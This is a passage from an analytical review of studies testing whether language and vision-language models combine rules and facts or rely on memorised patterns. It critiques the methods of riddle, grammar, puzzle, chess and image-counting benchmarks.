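The human comparison is flawed because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the participants had no memorised solution to mislead them. Someone who has told the horse joke for years might also answer "the horse is called Friday" before noticing the word Monday. A closer comparison would use people who know the originals. The models might also do better with extended reasoning, which none of them used here.

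### Sentences with the same grammar

Scivetti and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ordinary grammar. Their test uses constructions, which are sentence patterns with their own meanings. "He hammered the metal flat" follows the pattern subject-verb-object-adjective, and readers understand from the pattern that the hammering made the metal flat. "I bought the apples fresh" has the same pattern, but the buying did not make the apples fresh.

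In the first experiment, models read 435 sentences, each paired with a statement, and judged whether the statement followed from the sentence or contradicted it. The sentences used common constructions, often with less common words, as in "I brushed my hair smooth". The second experiment used 99 items whose sentences had the same grammatical form as some of those constructions but a different meaning. For example, one sentence describes an emperor who buried scholars alive, and a model should reject the statement that burying them caused them to be alive.

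| | Common constructions | Same form, different meaning | Loss beyond the human loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% | 23 points |
| GPT-o1 | 90% | 46% | 37 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% | 15 points |
| People | 90% | 83% | – |

GPT-3.5 scored only 26% in the second experiment, which is worse than guessing, so it must have made some systematic error. The individual mistakes suggest that models were applying the more common meaning. GPT-4o, for example, rejected the statement that the apples were completely fresh before the speaker bought them. Showing GPT-4o three worked examples from the first experiment raised its score there to 96% but left it at 57% in the second.

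The human scores measure how often Scivetti and colleagues agreed with one another's labels, so they are not a normal baseline. Linguists who study these constructions would probably find them easier than most readers do. The researchers also had no access to the training data, and assumed from what is known about English that the second set of constructions was less common.

The two sets contain different sentences, matched by category but not in individual pairs, so something other than familiarity could make the second set harder. For instance, a reader of the second set has to know that burial does not bring people to life, whereas the first set can often be answered from the grammatical pattern alone. The results are consistent with the models having learned to expect a certain meaning from the pattern, but they don't establish that the models had memorised particular sentences. The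 models tested are from 2024, and the gap may be smaller now.

### Checking the parts before the whole

A model can fail a question that combines several facts because it doesn't know one of them. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by counting a failure only if the model had first given each fact consistently across four wordings and then answered each sub-question correctly on its own. They call the share of wrong answers that remains "residual composition failure".

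The 390 questions concern the dates of historical events. In the simplest, a model must say which of two events more than 50 years apart came first. In others, it must put several events in order or pick out those that fall within a certain period. Three models with about 7 or 8 billion weights were almost equally reliable on the individual facts, at 88% to 90%, but differed sharply on the two-event questions. Qwen3-8B failed none of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% and DeepHermes 3 failed 47%.

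These percentages come from very few questions, because the checks removed so many. DeepHermes failed about 9 of 19, and Qwen2.5 failed 3 of 25. The difference between the best and worst models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two Qwen models could easily be.

Qwen2.5 failed 69.8% of questions that required four facts. The researchers then trained it further on two-fact and four-fact questions, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell to 24.5%, while its knowledge of the individual facts hardly changed. On eight-fact questions, the rate fell only from 81.1% to 74.2%, but it fell to 36.0% when the training included questions of that length. The model had learned to combine facts better at the lengths it was trained on, much as the networks in the SCAN experiments handled short commands but not long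 ones.

Training on written reasoning had the opposite effect. A version trained to imitate worked solutions failed 76.9% of four-fact questions, more than before this training. It also did worse than a version trained on the final answers alone. The model may have imitated the form of a solution instead of doing some of the work needed to find one, though a different selection of worked solutions might have given a better result.

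Allowing Qwen3-8B to reason at length before answering corrected 23 of the 32 failures that the researchers rechecked. Its failure rate on ordering events fell to 4%, but it still failed 53% of the questions about which events came after a given date. The original result is therefore better evidence of how well the model could combine facts in a short answer than of whether it could combine them at all.

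Yu and colleagues also read 251 failures across models and found that 70 of them, or 28%, were problems of format or scoring. They tested Qwen2.5 on questions about invented people, places and numbers, with all the facts supplied in the prompt. They report that it failed 88.9% of the questions for which it had passed the checks, but their results for the separate tasks add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 77.8%. Either figure supports their conclusion that looking up the facts was not the main difficulty.

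*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an even larger gap between applying skills separately and combining them. Its models had learned individual skills, such as operations on digits and edits to records. When a model had to apply two of these skills in a single response, its average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%. When it applied one skill and then received the result as input for the other, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

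Median accuracy was 100% when the same digit skills were combined with operations familiar from training. This looks like a difference between memorised and new combinations, but the familiar and unfamiliar tests used different operations. *When Skills Fail to Compose* acknowledges that its comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of the operation itself.

Checking whether a model knows each part of a problem can show that it failed to combine what it knew, but not that its correct answers elsewhere came from recall. A tester still needs a familiar version of the same problem to show that.

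### Long answers and impossible puzzles

A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to composition. The best-known dispute about this concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help much.

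The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. Suppose each move takes ten tokens and a model makes the right move 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

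This imaginary model never becomes worse at choosing a move, yet its score collapses between 7 and 12 disks. With 13 disks, a correct answer would exceed the Apple researchers' limit of 64,000 tokens. A falling score on longer problems therefore doesn't by itself show that a model applies the method less reliably.

Alex Lawsen raised the problem of output limits in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that contains some errors and that he later described as a joke. He asked models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks instead of writing out the solution, and they did. This avoids the limit, but many textbooks contain such a program, so a model could have produced it from memory. The puzzle is a poor test of composition in either form because its solution is so familiar.

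Lawsen's other, decisive objection was that the Apple researchers had included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and counted every answer to them as a failure. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable river crossings, models succeeded even with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could answer in smaller stages. Output limits therefore explain only part of the Hanoi result.

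The Apple researchers also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suggested that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training. That may be true, but river crossings are also harder per move, because they require some search, whereas the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for the next move. Distinguishing lack of exposure from greater difficulty would require testing the model on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same puzzle.

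### Gaps that have narrowed or closed

People once scored far above language models on two benchmarks, but they no longer clearly do. SimpleBench consists of trick questions and everyday problems about space, time and social situations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that models answer 213 six-option questions and that their score is the average of five attempts.

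People scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, while the best model on its leaderboard in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 76.4%. A year later, the project had struck out the claim on its website that people outperformed every model. The browser company Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. Tabbit warns that it could not recheck these figures against the original.

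The human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, or 225 answers in all. Even if those answers were independent, chance alone would give the human average a margin of error of about five points in either direction. The scores therefore do not show whether the best models are better or worse than people at these questions.

SimpleBench was also not a paired test, so a low score could reflect either a stored response to a familiar-sounding question or weak spatial reasoning. The recent high scores are similarly ambiguous because some of the questions are public and later models may have trained on them.

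ARC-AGI-3 is designed to prevent recall by using only new material. It contains 135 small interactive games that a player has to work out without instructions. The blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that the leading models failed almost completely in spring 2026, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. In an analysis at the time, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, described false analogies, in which a model treated an unfamiliar game as one it already knew. This would be a form of substitution that a tester can observe directly, because the model acts on the wrong game's rules.

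By September those scores were badly out of date. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and said it had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once the model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people.

A low score on games like these would not necessarily mean that a model generalises poorly. For example, if the software connecting a model to a long game dropped earlier moves from the model's input, the model might lose track of the game and fail even though it could have worked out the rules.

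## Chess positions from familiar to random

Testers can estimate how familiar a chess position is to a model without seeing its training data, because databases of past games record how often each position has occurred. The rules are the same in a popular opening as in a new position, and chess engines, programs that play far better than any person, can grade the moves in both. There are about 10⁴³ legal positions, so a model can have memorised only a tiny fraction of them.

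Pleiss and colleagues first checked where in a game familiar positions occur. They simulated 50 games of strong play and looked up each position in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games between strong players. Coverage was high in the opening, then fell quickly to its lowest point around move 30, when about 20 pieces remained. It rose again late in the game because the researchers also counted any position with seven pieces or fewer as covered, since complete tables of solutions exist for these positions.

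### Three sets of positions

Using these results, they built three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in the database. The researchers worked outwards from the starting position and abandoned any line of play that fell below that number.
- Near-distribution positions come from ten random legal moves by each side. The researchers discarded any that appeared in the database. Much of the usual structure survives, including most of the pawns.
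- Random boards have two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, scattered over random squares. They meet the basic conditions for a legal position but look nothing like a normal game.

The random boards are recombined items because the pieces and rules are familiar but the arrangement is not. Psychologists used similar boards to test people's recall, but here the models had to choose a move.

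Each model received the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists the board's contents row by row. Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 at their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-5 again with moderate reasoning. They collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026.

### Scoring the moves

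The engine Stockfish graded each move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If it rates a position at +50 for the player before a move and −250 after it, the move has lost 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight. The loss for one move ranges from 0 to 1,000, and an illegal move counts as 1,000.

To compare unfamiliar positions with familiar ones, Pleiss and colleagues divide one average by the other:

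generalisation ratio = average loss on random boards ÷ average loss on familiar positions

A ratio of 1 means the model plays equally well on both. The researchers say the ratio is meaningful only if the model beats random play on familiar positions, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did not.

The models gave every move in two notations. In the table, GPT-5's illegal-move rates come from the second notation and all other figures from the first. GPT-5's losses at minimal reasoning are derived from the percentage improvements that Pleiss and colleagues report.

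| Model | Illegal, familiar | Illegal, near-distribution | Illegal, random | Loss, familiar | Loss, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14.0 | 728.6 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 34.8 | 829.7 | 24 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | about 51 | about 846 | 16 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 11.7 | 298.8 | 25 |

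All the models did much worse on random boards, but the ratio of their loss on random boards to their loss in openings is a poor way to compare them. Gemini played better than Claude on both kinds of position, yet its ratio is more than twice as high. Reasoning cut GPT-5's loss on random boards by about 547 centipawns, but its ratio rose from 16 to 25. If a model plays openings almost perfectly, the ratio's denominator is very small, so the ratio can be high even if the model also plays unfamiliar positions fairly well.

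Pleiss and colleagues similarly infer from relative gains that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used an average of 3,426 tokens on familiar positions, 11,800 on near-distribution ones and 16,953 on random boards. Its loss fell by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on familiar positions but by only 3.8% on random boards.

The pattern reverses when the gain is measured in centipawns. Each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by about 12 centipawns on familiar positions and 32 on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues reasonably prefer percentages because the starting losses were so different. But a hard position takes more work than an easy one even for a player who works everything out from the rules, so a lower gain per token is weak evidence of memorisation.

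### Do unfamiliar boards weaken the rules?

Pleiss and colleagues put most weight on the illegal moves. The rules of movement are the same on every board, and checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps and no strategic judgement. A player who knows the rules should therefore be slower on a strange board, but no less accurate. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023) in which experts and novices had to detect a particular kind of attack on the king. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time, even with an unfamiliar notation for the pieces. But this task was much simpler than choosing a move, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their own boards.

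The argument is stronger than one based on move quality, but the three sets do not test the same rules equally. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must end the attack immediately, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. The player to move was in check in 0.4% of familiar positions, 3.4% of near-distribution positions and 54.0% of random boards.

Suppose a model moves every piece correctly but ignores check, and nine in ten of the moves it makes when in check leave its king in check. Its illegal-move rate would be about 0.4% on familiar positions, 3% on near-distribution ones and 49% on random boards. These figures are close to Gemini's 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6%, even though the imaginary model has the same flaw on all three kinds of position. A steep rise in illegal moves can therefore come from ignoring one rule that rarely applies in familiar positions.

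The results for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning fit this explanation well. It made 59 illegal moves on the 270 random boards with a check (21.9%) and two on the 230 without one (about 0.9%). Check explains less for the other models. Even among positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% on near-distribution positions to 51.7% on random boards, and the other models' rates rose too. Some of the increase may well be due to unfamiliarity, but the overall rates exaggerate its effect.

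Pleiss and colleagues counted 14.4% of Claude's answers as illegal because they could not find a validly written move in them. Most of these failures occurred because Claude reached the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which it did on 200 random boards, one near-distribution position and no familiar positions. Each time, it had started to reason in ordinary text, although the prompt asked for only a move and a short explanation in a fixed format.

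Excluding the cut-off answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate on random boards from 72.0% (360 of 500) to 54.3% (163 of 300), so more than half of the 360 "illegal moves" were unfinished answers. The lower rate isn't a fair estimate either, because Claude probably ran out of space on the boards that were hardest for it. It is legitimate to test whether a model can follow a format, but a failure to do so is weak evidence about whether it can apply the rules for moving pieces.

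A model might also have trouble reading an unfamiliar board. Tokens usually match common sequences of characters, so the FEN of a popular opening may form a few familiar tokens, while that of a random board breaks into unusual fragments. Pleiss and colleagues argue that a system with a general grasp of the rules should cope with such input, but a model that misreads the board can apply the rules correctly and still make an illegal move. They found the same pattern whichever of two notations the models answered in, but they tried only one notation for the input. Giving the models a picture of the board, or a list of pieces and squares, would help to separate reading errors from rule errors.

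### Why weaker moves prove less

Choosing a good move on a random board is also harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Because the pieces are scattered, a player can often win or lose a piece immediately, so the same lapse does more damage than it would in a quiet opening. The sets differ in the number of pieces and legal moves. Near-distribution positions are an imperfect control because random play leaves pieces undefended too.

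Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned entirely by playing against itself, gives some idea of the effect. With two seconds per position, it made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets. If those figures are for familiar positions and random boards, its loss was about 14 times as large on random boards, not far below GPT-5's ratio of 16 at minimal reasoning. Random boards were probably unfamiliar to the engine as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty. It does show that an engine can have a ratio this large and still play excellently on every set.

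Pleiss and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty by excluding illegal moves and dividing each model's loss by that of a player who picks legal moves at random. On familiar positions, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per legal move, about a quarter of the random player's loss. On random boards, none of the GPT models at their lowest settings beat the random player. This makes it hard to argue that the models played well in difficult positions, but it doesn't show that they relied on memory in the openings. A player with general but shallow chess skills could also do well in quiet positions and fail in sharp ones. The researchers describe the move-quality results as consistent with a general effect of difficulty.

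They also report that progress slowed between model generations, especially on unfamiliar positions. Average loss fell by 71% on familiar positions and 9% on random boards from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by 70% and 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Three models are too few to establish a trend. The loss on random boards also comes largely from 1,000-point penalties for illegal moves. Turning on moderate reasoning reduced that loss by 65%, far more than either new generation did.

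### A model that knows only chess

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about a model they trained themselves. The model is a transformer with 270 million weights, trained on about 525 million positions from online games, each labelled with the move that Stockfish rated best. It picks a move from the current position without searching ahead.

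The researchers controlled the training data, so they could ensure that some combinations of pieces never appeared in it. They removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of the same side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on these and other unusual positions. The table shows how often its move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's first choice.

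| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles like those in training | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with held-out combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Extreme boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The puzzle results are good evidence of compositional generalisation. The model had never seen three queens of one colour, but it moved pieces correctly and found the best move almost as often as on ordinary puzzles. It made only four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, all involving pinned pieces, which cannot move because they shield their own king from attack. A pinned piece appeared in 342 puzzles, so the model usually followed this rule too.

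Much of the fall in the last column has other causes. A puzzle normally has only one good move, while a starting position has several, so a strong player may choose a different one from Stockfish's choice. When Mészáros and colleagues accepted any of Stockfish's top ten moves, the score on shuffled starting positions rose to 88.8%. But those positions have at most 20 legal moves, so a random legal move would be in the top ten at least half the time.

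On the extreme boards, White has two to four rooks and three to 15 knights, and Black has only a king. White is therefore never in check and never has a pinned piece, so most illegal moves must come from moving a piece in a way it can't move or onto an occupied square. A legal-move rate of 90.2% is less impressive on these boards than it would be on the random boards of Pleiss and colleagues.

The 2% match with Stockfish's first choice is also ambiguous, because several winning moves may be equally good when White has so many pieces. But the model chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves only 13.8% of the time. With nine knights and three rooks, White has very roughly 70 legal moves, so random legal moves would match the first choice about 1.4% of the time and the top ten about 14%. The model seems to still follow most of the rules of movement but to choose moves about as well as chance.

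The same split is milder in whole games. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 96% of the model's moves were legal, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened engines. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though Black's aim is to capture all the pawns and the model had never seen that objective in training.

The paper's 2026 conference version has a more cautious title, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, and describes the model's grasp of the rules as robust and its strategy as more limited. This summarises the results better than the original title's general claim of compositionality.

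### A small model that solves puzzles

High puzzle scores do not require a broad understanding of chess. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a language model with 25 million weights, only on positions paired with best moves. Its best version found the right move in 84.6% of positions from puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-weight model trained on games, puzzles and writing about chess, did so in 27.9%. In a broader test of 20 puzzle types, including some short checkmates, KinGPT's first move was correct 70.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the 4-billion-weight C1-4B. The two models answered different samples in that test.

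Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains such scores. KinGPT can only suggest chess moves, so its success shows that a high puzzle score is poor evidence that a model can explain a position or play a full game. Its success is weaker evidence of memorisation. Tang removed exact copies of the test positions from the training data, and the model had fewer than two weights for each of its 13.4 million training positions, so it could hardly have stored every position in full. It must have learned patterns that carry over to new puzzles of the same kind. Without a test on much stranger positions, it is unclear whether those patterns amount to rules.

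A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for one trained on positions from engine games. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of position, but the second version also had only 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer, and was trained on each of them thousands of times. A larger set of engine games might have led to a much higher rate of legal moves.

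### Why the conclusions differ

Differences in training are probably one reason that Pleiss and colleagues found many illegal moves and Mészáros and colleagues found few. The chess-only model saw over half a billion positions with good moves, while a general language model learns from whatever chess is in its training text. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, and all of them stopped improving far below expert level. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little chess beforehand to benefit more from the extra training. Failure on random boards may therefore reflect poor chess training rather than a broader inability of language models to generalise compositionally.

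The two kinds of model also differ in their input and output formats. The chess-only model always receives a position as 77 tokens and picks from a fixed list of 1,968 possible moves, so, unlike Claude, it can't run out of space or write an unreadable answer.

How a test defines an unfamiliar board matters even more. A game position with a third queen is still mostly ordinary, whereas a random board has almost nothing in common with a normal game and often includes a check. With moderate reasoning, about 99% of GPT-5's moves were legal on random boards without a check. The chess-only model's moves were legal 90.2% of the time on its extreme boards, which also had no checks. The boards differ too much to rank the models, but the results are much closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Testing both models on the same boards would be more informative than comparing averages again.

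In both studies, many of the remaining errors concern king safety. Working out how a knight moves requires looking at only a few squares, but checking whether a move exposes the king requires combining that move with the possible replies of every enemy piece. A single legality score mixes this more demanding form of composition with the simpler rules.

Supplying the legal moves can separate knowing the rules from choosing good moves. In *LLM Chess* (2025), models play whole games against an opponent that moves at random, and they can request a list of legal moves. Many models still had trouble finishing games or winning consistently, though models with extended reasoning did clearly better. The benchmark does not measure how familiar each position is.

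### Newer models and altered rules

New puzzles can prevent a model from recalling an exact answer. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with a single best move, from computer-generated games that began with six random moves by each side. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, every leading model scored below 40%. Five experienced players each tried 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%. Their puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, so the raw scores probably understate the best players' lead. But the benchmark has no familiar positions for comparison, so it cannot show how much recall helps.

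In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to control difficulty by rotating the board. Rotation leaves the strength of each side unchanged if there are no pawns, which can move in only one direction. Six models estimated the value of positions. GPT-5.1's average error was about 362 centipawns on standard positions and over 2,500 on rotated ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo were much more consistent.

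Song and colleagues see GPT-5.1's result as a sign that it relies on familiar patterns. However, they generated their pawnless boards through long sequences of random moves, so the unrotated versions were probably no more common in its training data than the rotated ones. The inconsistency shows that the model lacks a stable way of evaluating a board, but it doesn't show that the model memorised one version. Consistency alone wouldn't prove understanding either, since a model that rated every position as equal would be perfectly consistent.

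Changing the rules while keeping the board avoids most of these problems. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti used atomic chess, a variant in which a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. They selected 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a terrible mistake in atomic chess, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to play each position under both sets of rules. The models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. More reasoning narrowed this gap but did not close it.

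The board text was identical in both conditions, so the difference cannot be explained by an unusual arrangement of pieces or an unusual input. Performance collapsed when the researchers left the new rule out of the prompt, so the models were using it to some extent. In a common error, a model correctly worked out that a move would fail under atomic rules and then played it anyway. This looks like a habit from ordinary chess overriding the calculation.

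Atomic chess may still be harder, since every capture has more consequences to work out. The positions were also chosen so that favouring the ordinary move would harm performance as much as possible. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* explains that the selected positions measure how models perform when old knowledge conflicts with the new rule, rather than on average. The effect was hidden in an unselected set of positions. Counting how often the models' bad moves were the best moves in ordinary chess would help distinguish recall from miscalculation, because a player who had only miscalculated would have no particular reason to choose those moves.

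## Image tests on familiar objects and new combinations

Pictures, like atomic chess, can put a model's habits in conflict with the evidence. A model can answer "four" to a question about a dog's legs without counting them, because nearly all dogs have four. If someone edits the picture to add a fifth leg, the learned answer no longer matches the picture.

### Animals with extra legs

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on images of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a five-legged puma or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. The models made no errors on 66 unaltered images. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of task, and 75.7% of their answers matched the count or fact expected for the unaltered version.

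The average overstates the models' performance because one task used optical illusions, half of them unaltered, with yes-or-no questions that guessing gets right half the time. The models average 11.4% on the other six tasks.

Memory does not explain all the errors. For one task, the researchers designed grids in which the number of marks per cell rose towards the centre, except in one cell that broke the pattern. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.4% of the time, and 43.5% of their answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. No model could have memorised these grids, so an answer that fits an expectation does not show that the expectation came from training.

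Some of the images were also hard to judge. People working under a time limit scored anywhere from about 45% to 96%.

### Matched pairs of images

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) kept most counts small and used the paired design found in language tests. For example, an image generator drew a cat with one tail, then edited the picture to add two more tails and changed nothing else. The researchers checked every image by hand. The 554 pairs cover 379 subjects, from giraffes to national flags. Each question offered four numbers, including the true count and the usual one.

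The researchers tested 16 models with reasoning turned off. Fourteen were open models that anyone can download, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| People, majority vote | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The models lost 42.1 points, compared with 1.4 for people. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images but did worse on altered ones than the open model Gemma 4 31B, which scored 64.6%.

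The wrong answers suggest that the models relied on learned expectations. On altered images, 39.1% of all answers were the usual count and 11.4% were some other wrong number, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. A model that picked a wrong option at random would choose the usual count a third of the time. When the models completed a sentence without being given options, the share was still about 74%, so the options did not create this pattern.

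However, the 42 points reflect both how often expectations misled the models on altered images and how often they made up for poor counting on ordinary ones. A model that can't count eight legs can still give the right answer for a normal spider. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, while ordinary images showed no such decline. Testing the models on things with no usual number, such as coins on a table, would show how well they count without an expectation to help or mislead them.

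Models gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed (64% to 67% of images) than when one had been added (22% to 36%). They were right on 20% of altered insects and other crawling creatures but on 82% of altered houses. A cottage with three chimneys is unusual but possible, so the expectation of a usual count is probably weaker for houses. Insects also have more parts to count, and the parts are thinner.

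### Blurring, warnings and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the picture.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy on altered images | Answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Allow reasoning before the answer | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
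| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name did not trigger the expectation. The blurring result suggests that recognising the animal in the picture triggered it, at least in part. Blurring cannot remove this cue completely, because an unblurred leg or feather still looks like part of a bird.

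Vo and colleagues had found a much larger effect when they removed the background, with accuracy rising by 21 points to 38.1%. For flags and game boards, though, removing the background could also change the object itself, so the gain does not come only from removing distractions.

The warning raised the models' average to 53.8%, while people's score hardly changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%. The design of the human test weakens this comparison. To qualify, annotators had to pass a trial of ten images, six of them altered, so even those who saw no warning knew what to expect. Each human answer was also the majority vote of 25 annotators. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A typical person would therefore probably score below 97.5%, though they are unlikely to do as badly as the models.

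The main result comes from models with reasoning turned off, so it describes quick answers. Turning reasoning on helped only a little, but the researchers tried this on only four open models, with a single run each, and not on GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. The longest reasoning may have occurred on the hardest questions, so the decline does not show that extra reasoning caused errors.

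### Information that the models had

A model might give the usual count because it didn't detect the extra leg, or because it detected the leg but still answered from expectation. Vo and colleagues looked for the count with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The probe was 95.26% accurate on leg counting using only the output of the model's image-processing component, so that component had apparently preserved information about the extra leg. But a probe can also pick up accidental traces of editing, so its high accuracy doesn't prove that the model represented anything like a count.

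Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention to the counted parts just before the models answered. It was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma 3 4B. This is only a correlation, and parts that are easy to see may both attract more attention and be easier to count.

The researchers therefore increased the attention directly by doubling or tripling the weight that selected attention heads gave to the counted parts. In some settings, they also hid the rest of the image from those heads. All 14 open models improved, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models already had some of the evidence they needed but underused it.

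That conclusion is plausible, but the gains probably overstate the effect because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. If a setting had no real effect but randomly switched 5% of the answers between right and wrong, the net change over 554 images would typically be about one point in either direction. The best of 12 such independent settings would show a gain of about 1.5 points. The researchers also say the change adds no information, but it directs the model to the altered part, which someone had marked by hand.

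### Ignoring evidence or failing to compose

A model that ignores a dog's fifth leg may still be able to combine "dog" with "five legs". If it can't, it should also fail on an invented five-legged creature, which has no usual number of legs. If it can but relies on expectation for familiar animals, it should succeed on the invented creature and fail on the dog.

CounterCount does not include this comparison. Its mythical creatures also have usual counts, such as one horn for a unicorn. But the models were right on about half of the altered images, so they could sometimes report an unusual count for a familiar thing. A general inability to compose would not explain why they succeeded so often, or why removed parts were so much harder than added ones. The errors in which models gave the usual count are better described as substitution, where the model reports a stored fact instead of what the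 picture shows.

A test of composition therefore needs combinations that are new but not surprising, so that the system has no strong expectation to rely on. Early tests often did not meet this condition.

### Captions with the same words

Winoground, which Tristan Thrush and colleagues introduced in 2022, has 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that detects only which objects are present cannot match the captions to the images.

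The model gives each of the four possible pairings a score, and it solves the item if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible rankings meet this condition, so guessing solves one item in six. None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested did much better than chance.

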